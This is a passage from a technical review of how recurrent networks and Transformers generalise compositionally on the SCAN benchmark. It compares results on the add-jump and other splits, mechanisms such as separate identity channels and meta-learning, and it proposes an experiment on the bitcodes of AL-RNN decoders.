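In the random split, each phrase appears in a given position, such as just before "and", in about 82 training commands. Nearly every test command therefore combines two phrases that each appeared in the same position dozens of times during training.

Because the grammar is finite, we can calculate how a network would score if it had memorised every phrase in its training commands and could join any two of them in the right order, at any length, but couldn't break a phrase into words. The table compares this score on each test, in percent, with that of the LSTM without attention tested by Lake and Baroni and by Loula and colleagues.

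| Test | Joining only | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 99.7 |
| Turn-left | 32.9 | 90.0 |
| Length | 19.8 | 13.8 |
| Add-jump | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| "Jump around right" | 0 | 98.4 |
| Any verb with "around right" | 0 | 2.5 |

The 4.2% on add-jump comes from 326 of the 7,706 test commands, such as "jump and walk twice", in which "jump" has no modifier. All the others require the network to apply "left", "twice" or another modifier to "jump".

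The LSTM scores 98.4% on "jump around right", where joining phrases alone would score 0%, so it does more than join phrases. On add-jump, however, it mostly failed even to join "jump" to phrases it knew, since the median network got only two commands right, both among the 326. A mechanism for joining phrases may therefore not work for every phrase, and we can't tell from the sign changes in Brenner and Koppe's decoder whether their mechanism would work for an unfamiliar one.

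The word exchanges of Soulos and colleagues have a similar limit. They put "jump" into roles that it had often filled during training, whereas a network trained on the add-jump split has never had to represent "jump" before "twice". The network could still combine "jump" with this new role correctly if it stores fillers and roles as separate components, but if it has a separate vector for each word-role pair, it has had no training for this one. Add-jump would therefore test the stronger claim that fillers and roles are stored separately, which the exchanges did not settle.

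### Whether "compositional generalization" is the right name

Brenner and Koppe present their SCAN results under the heading "Nonlinear Decoding Enables Compositional Generalization". *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) also applies the term "compositional generalization" to the random split. But Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) state in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* that the random split does not test for compositional generalization.

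There is a reasonable case for the heading, since Patel and colleagues describe compositional generalization as combining known phrases into novel sentences, and most of the random split requires this. The ability isn't trivial. Lake and Baroni's LSTM failed on most new commands when it had seen nearly every phrase but too few pairings. Any full solution to SCAN also requires joining phrases. All but 20 of the add-jump test commands contain "and" or "after", so a network that can't handle the boundary between the two phrases will fail on those commands even if it handles "twice" well.

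The word "enables" is harder to defend, because training and test accuracy rose and fell together in these experiments. If nonlinear decoding specifically helped networks to generalise, linear networks should learn the training commands but fail on new ones. The ReLU units helped the networks carry out both training and new commands, which is a finding about what the networks can learn to compute.

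Success on the random split is also a poor predictor of success on the systematic splits. Patel and colleagues varied the size of a Transformer and found that every version was nearly perfect on the random split, but the larger ones tended to do worse on commands with "jump". The findings therefore extend only to new pairs of practised phrases. Studying changes that make networks pass the systematic splits is a more useful way to learn what systematic generalisation requires.

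### More verbs in training

Patel and colleagues added new verbs to the training data that follow the same grammar as "walk", such as "swim" and "clap". "Jump" still appeared only on its own, the test commands stayed the same, and the training set did not grow. As the number of verbs rose, both LSTMs and Transformers improved on the "jump" commands until they got nearly all of them right. With enough verbs, a Transformer did well after only 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number.

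The extra verbs helped only if the network saw them in several composed commands. Networks struggled when trained on a skewed set in which a tenth of the verbs had 500 composed commands each, three tenths had 10, and the rest had one.

A plausible explanation is that a network trained on three composed verbs can learn each verb's behaviour separately, while a network trained on dozens does better to treat them alike. Consistent with this, the learned vector for "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs as their number grew. Lake and Baroni had likewise found the vector for "jump" far from those of other verbs in a network that failed, but both findings are correlations.

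A transfer experiment gives stronger evidence. Patel and colleagues first trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then continued training on the original SCAN commands, in which "jump" appears only on its own. The network generalised very poorly when all its weights could change in the second stage, but almost perfectly when they froze the encoder and decoder and trained only the word vectors and the output layer. The frozen weights had never been trained on "jump", so the operations they had learned for "twice" and "around" must have been general enough to work on a new verb with a suitable vector.

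Without freezing, the network performed poorly. It started with general operations, but further training on SCAN's few verbs spoiled them. This suggests that add-jump networks fail because training leads them to a less general solution, even when they could reach a general one.

These experiments test only new verbs. By the same reasoning, a network might need many directions to learn "around" as a general operation, but SCAN has only "left" and "right". When "around right" is missing from training, the network has to learn the operation from "around left" alone.

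### Separate channels for word identity and function

Li and colleagues changed the network's architecture rather than its training data. They argue that an ordinary network can fit the add-jump training set with a rule such as "commands of more than one word never produce JUMP". To prevent this, they designed the network so that the order of the actions doesn't depend on which verb the command contains.

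Each word $i$ has two learned vectors, $p_i$ for its identity and $f_i$ for its function. An encoder and decoder receive only the function vectors. At output step $j$, the decoder produces attention weights $a_{j,i}$ over the words of the command, and the network computes

$$v_j = \sum_i a_{j,i}\, p_i.$$

A single layer then converts $v_j$ into an action. For "jump twice after look", the decoder should attend to "look", then "jump", then "jump" again, which gives LOOK JUMP JUMP. The decoder doesn't receive its previous action, because that would reveal the verb.

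During training, Li and colleagues also penalised large vectors and added random noise to both channels. Any difference between the function vectors of "jump" and "walk" then raises the training loss without improving predictions, so training should draw the vectors together. If they are close enough, the decoder treats the two words alike.

The network scored 98.8% on add-jump, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier method listed, and 99.7% on turn-left, compared with 92.0%. When no verb had appeared with "around right" in training, the network carried out 83.2% of the commands containing that phrase, though this score varied by about 13 points between runs.

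More verbs and separate channels may work for the same reason, since both encourage the network to process "jump" as it processes other verbs. The separate channels depend on knowledge that the designers supplied. They also let the decoder point at one word at a time, a strategy that Bastings and colleagues did not consider composition in any interesting sense. The recurrent networks that Soulos and colleagues and Brenner and Koppe analysed have to keep identity and order in the same vector, so any separation between the two has to come from training.

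### Meta-learning on shuffled meanings

In meta-learning, a network trains on many small problems to get better at solving new ones. *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (Lake, 2019) applied this to an LSTM with attention and an external memory. Each training problem, or episode, reassigned the four movement verbs to the four movement actions, so "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in the next. The network received 20 example commands with their actions and had to carry out 20 others under the same assignment.

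The four verbs can be assigned to their four actions in 24 ways, and Lake withheld the true assignment from training. In the test, the memory held only the four verbs with their true actions, and the network had to carry out the composed "jump" commands without changing its weights. It solved the add-jump task and several other SCAN tests, but it failed to produce action sequences longer than those in training.

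Because the meanings kept changing, the network couldn't store the meaning of "jump" in its weights. It had to look that meaning up in its memory and keep it separate from the pattern for "twice". The training data produced something like the separation that Li and colleagues built into their architecture.

However, this test is easier than the original add-jump split. The training episodes drew on all SCAN commands, so the network had practised "jump twice" with other meanings assigned to "jump". In five of the 23 training assignments, "jump" kept its true meaning and only other verbs were shuffled, so "jump twice" could appear with the correct answer, JUMP JUMP. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* raises the related objection that the method needs grammars already known to resemble the target.

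Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, examined what networks learn from such training. They rebuilt Lake's LSTM and Lake and Baroni's 2023 Transformer. They used SCAN only to check their LSTM against the original code, and the learning curves matched closely. They measured the limits on a different task, in which each episode has its own small grammar. Four invented words stand for colours, and three others are functions that repeat or rearrange them. The network gets 14 examples and has to answer new queries, with inputs and outputs of at most eight symbols each.

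The Transformer answered 95.2% of the standard test queries correctly, and the LSTM 87.8%. But 178 of the 200 test grammars used a set of three rule forms that had already occurred together in training. More controlled tests gave a different picture:

| Test | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of two symbols | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Inputs of eight symbols | 64.5% | 10.5% |
| New pairings of familiar rule parts | 95% | 89% |
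| A rule with its function word in an unfamiliar position, or another unfamiliar form | 13–45% | 13–45% |

The range in the last row covers both networks and several kinds of change.

The most striking failure involved two functions, one that reverses its arguments and one that keeps their order. Both kinds of rule were familiar, and the examples showed how to combine them. When a query applied the reversing function, then the order-keeping function, then the reversing function again, the Transformer got none right in one arrangement of the rules. It solved the inner and outer parts in 98.8% of cases when it received them as separate queries. Most of its wrong answers were what three reversals would have produced.

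Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the networks recombine familiar structures with new symbols but don't apply the rules systematically. SCAN has no counterpart to this last query, because a command contains at most one "and" or "after", so their result doesn't mean that the LSTM fails SCAN's add-jump test. It does mean that passing such a test is weak evidence that a network can compose rules more generally, because the test mostly requires using a new symbol in a practised structure. They trained each network only once in each configuration, so the exact scores could change with different starting weights.

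### The size of the initial weights

The scale of a recurrent network's starting weights can affect how it generalises. In *Task Representational Dynamics for Compositional Generalization During Context-Dependent Cognitive Tasks* (ICLR 2026), Chakravarthula, Cole and Ito trained networks on a task in which the right response to a stimulus depends on a combination of rules. Networks that started with small weights, at a scale of 0.01, generalised to rule combinations they had not seen, but those that started at a scale of 3.0 did not.

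Researchers call these two regimes rich and lazy learning. A lazy network starts with large weights and already responds to its inputs in many different ways, so small adjustments can be enough to fit the training data. A rich network starts with small weights and has to build its own features. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) describes a task where context determines which feature of a stimulus matters. Lazy networks keep the structure of the stimuli, while rich networks compress irrelevant features and represent the two contexts in separate directions.

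Chakravarthula and colleagues found that the rich networks' representations changed during a trial. While a stimulus arrived, activity varied along many directions related to the stimulus and few related to the context. The number of directions related to the response increased once an early response was possible. These measures were related to accuracy on new combinations from early in the trial, but the total number of directions in use was related to accuracy only near the response.

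Brenner and Koppe drew their initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. In a network of 128 units, random connections of that size shrink the hidden state to roughly a ninth of its size at every step, so the initial weights are clearly small. Their AL-RNNs may therefore lie near the rich end, although the memory penalty pushes some self-connections towards 1 during training and the two studies may define scale differently. Nobody has yet tested whether small initial weights help an AL-RNN on SCAN's systematic splits.

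The particular initial weights matter as well as their scale. *Memorize or generalize?* (2018) reports a large random search over the initial weights of standard recurrent networks on another composition task. The average run didn't learn a compositional solution, but a small share of runs learned a partly compositional one. An analysis of one trained network, such as the decoder with four ReLU units, could therefore miss solutions that the same architecture sometimes learns.

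### A circuit traced in a small Transformer

We have to look outside SCAN and recurrent networks for a mechanism that researchers have both traced and tested on new combinations. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied a Transformer with two encoder and two decoder layers that learns from examples in each episode. It got 94% of 2,000 held-out episodes right.

Suppose A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and an example shows that "B S D" gives pink, blue, pink. The network represents the function S as a pattern of positions: third, first, third. For the new query "A S B", it links A to the first position and B to the third, then follows the same pattern to produce blue, red, blue. It needs no other representation of what S means.

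Tang and colleagues found the parts responsible by disabling attention heads, the components that move information between symbols. They then edited the network's activity, and the output changed as they had predicted. The separation of content from position resembles the fillers and roles that Soulos and colleagues looked for, but Tang and colleagues also have evidence of how the network uses content and position to produce its answer.

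The same circuit may also explain the limits of such networks. Copying a pattern of positions works when one example shows the whole pattern, but there may be no such example for a chain of three functions. This would fit the failures Willkomm and colleagues found in a related Transformer, though neither study tested this explanation.

### Where SCAN stands now

Specialised systems solve SCAN's systematic splits, but models trained in the ordinary way still often fail on them. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that near-perfect results tend to depend on extra training data or large changes to the architecture.

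Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, report accuracy above 99% on every split they tested, including add-jump and length. Their system, MIRAGE, combines a Transformer of 1.19 million weights with a separate module that stores and applies rules. The Transformer is trained on random grammars rather than SCAN's training data, but it receives SCAN's complete grammar at test time. When Noviello and colleagues introduced small errors into that grammar, accuracy fell below 0.1%. An ordinary Transformer in the same study, trained directly on each split, scored 99.85% on the random split, 0.40% on add-jump and 13.58% on length.

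Much larger networks with general language training don't automatically do better than small recurrent ones. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained language models with 7 and 8 billion weights on SCAN. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored 12% and 18% on the length split and 69% and 78% on turn-left. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its whole answer, raised the best length score to 23% and the best turn-left score to 79%. Lake and Baroni's small LSTM had reached 90% on turn-left in 2018. Both language models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to the abilities of the strongest current models.

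### An experiment on networks that pass and fail add-jump

An analyst could use the AL-RNN to look directly for the difference between networks that succeed and networks that fail. The analyst would train many networks with a nonlinear encoder and four ReLU units in the decoder, adding Patel and colleagues' extra verbs to the training commands but still presenting "jump" only on its own. With an intermediate number of verbs, some runs might pass and others fail on the same training commands, so the training data wouldn't explain the difference. Someone would first have to show that extra verbs help AL-RNNs at all.

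The analyst would then compare each "jump" command with its "walk" counterpart, for example "jump left twice" with "walk left twice". Both commands require the same number of actions in the same pattern. The analyst would measure how often the decoder has the same bitcode at the same step for both, using the same comparison between "look" and "walk" commands as a baseline.

When the bitcodes match, the decoder applies the same linear rules to both starting states. If it runs without input, the difference between the two hidden states after $t$ steps is exactly

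$$g_t^{\text{jump}} - g_t^{\text{walk}} = F_{b_{t-1}} \cdots F_{b_1} F_{b_0}\,(g_0^{\text{jump}} - g_0^{\text{walk}}),$$

where $b_0, b_1, \dots$ are the shared bitcodes. The identity of the verb then travels through the decoder as one vector, and the readout has to convert it into JUMP instead of WALK at the right steps.

None of the three accounts makes a formal prediction for this experiment, but each suggests a different pattern:

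| Account | Networks that fail | Networks that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Joining familiar pieces | Bitcodes for "jump twice" follow those of lone "jump" or another practised piece | Bitcodes match "walk" for some phrases but not others, and the matches spread gradually as verbs are added |
| Word-role pairs | The encoder's vector lacks the usual contribution for a verb in that role | Replacing "walk" with "jump" adds nearly the same vector whenever the role is the same |
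| Switching between linear rules | The decoder switches at the wrong steps or enters the wrong regions | The decoder follows the same regions as for "walk" |

An intervention could then test whether the wrong bitcodes caused the failure. The analyst would start the decoder from the vector for "jump twice" but impose the bitcodes from "walk twice", so that every step uses the same linear rule as it would for "walk twice". If the output becomes JUMP JUMP, the starting vector was good enough and the wrong bitcodes caused the failure. If the output is still wrong, the problem lies in the starting vector, the linear rules or the readout.

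The 20 test commands without "and" or "after" are the best place to begin. Since they contain no boundary between phrases, a unit that responds only to such boundaries can't help with them. If imposing the signs also corrected the network's output on these commands, the decoder's switches would have to do more than join the two halves of a command.
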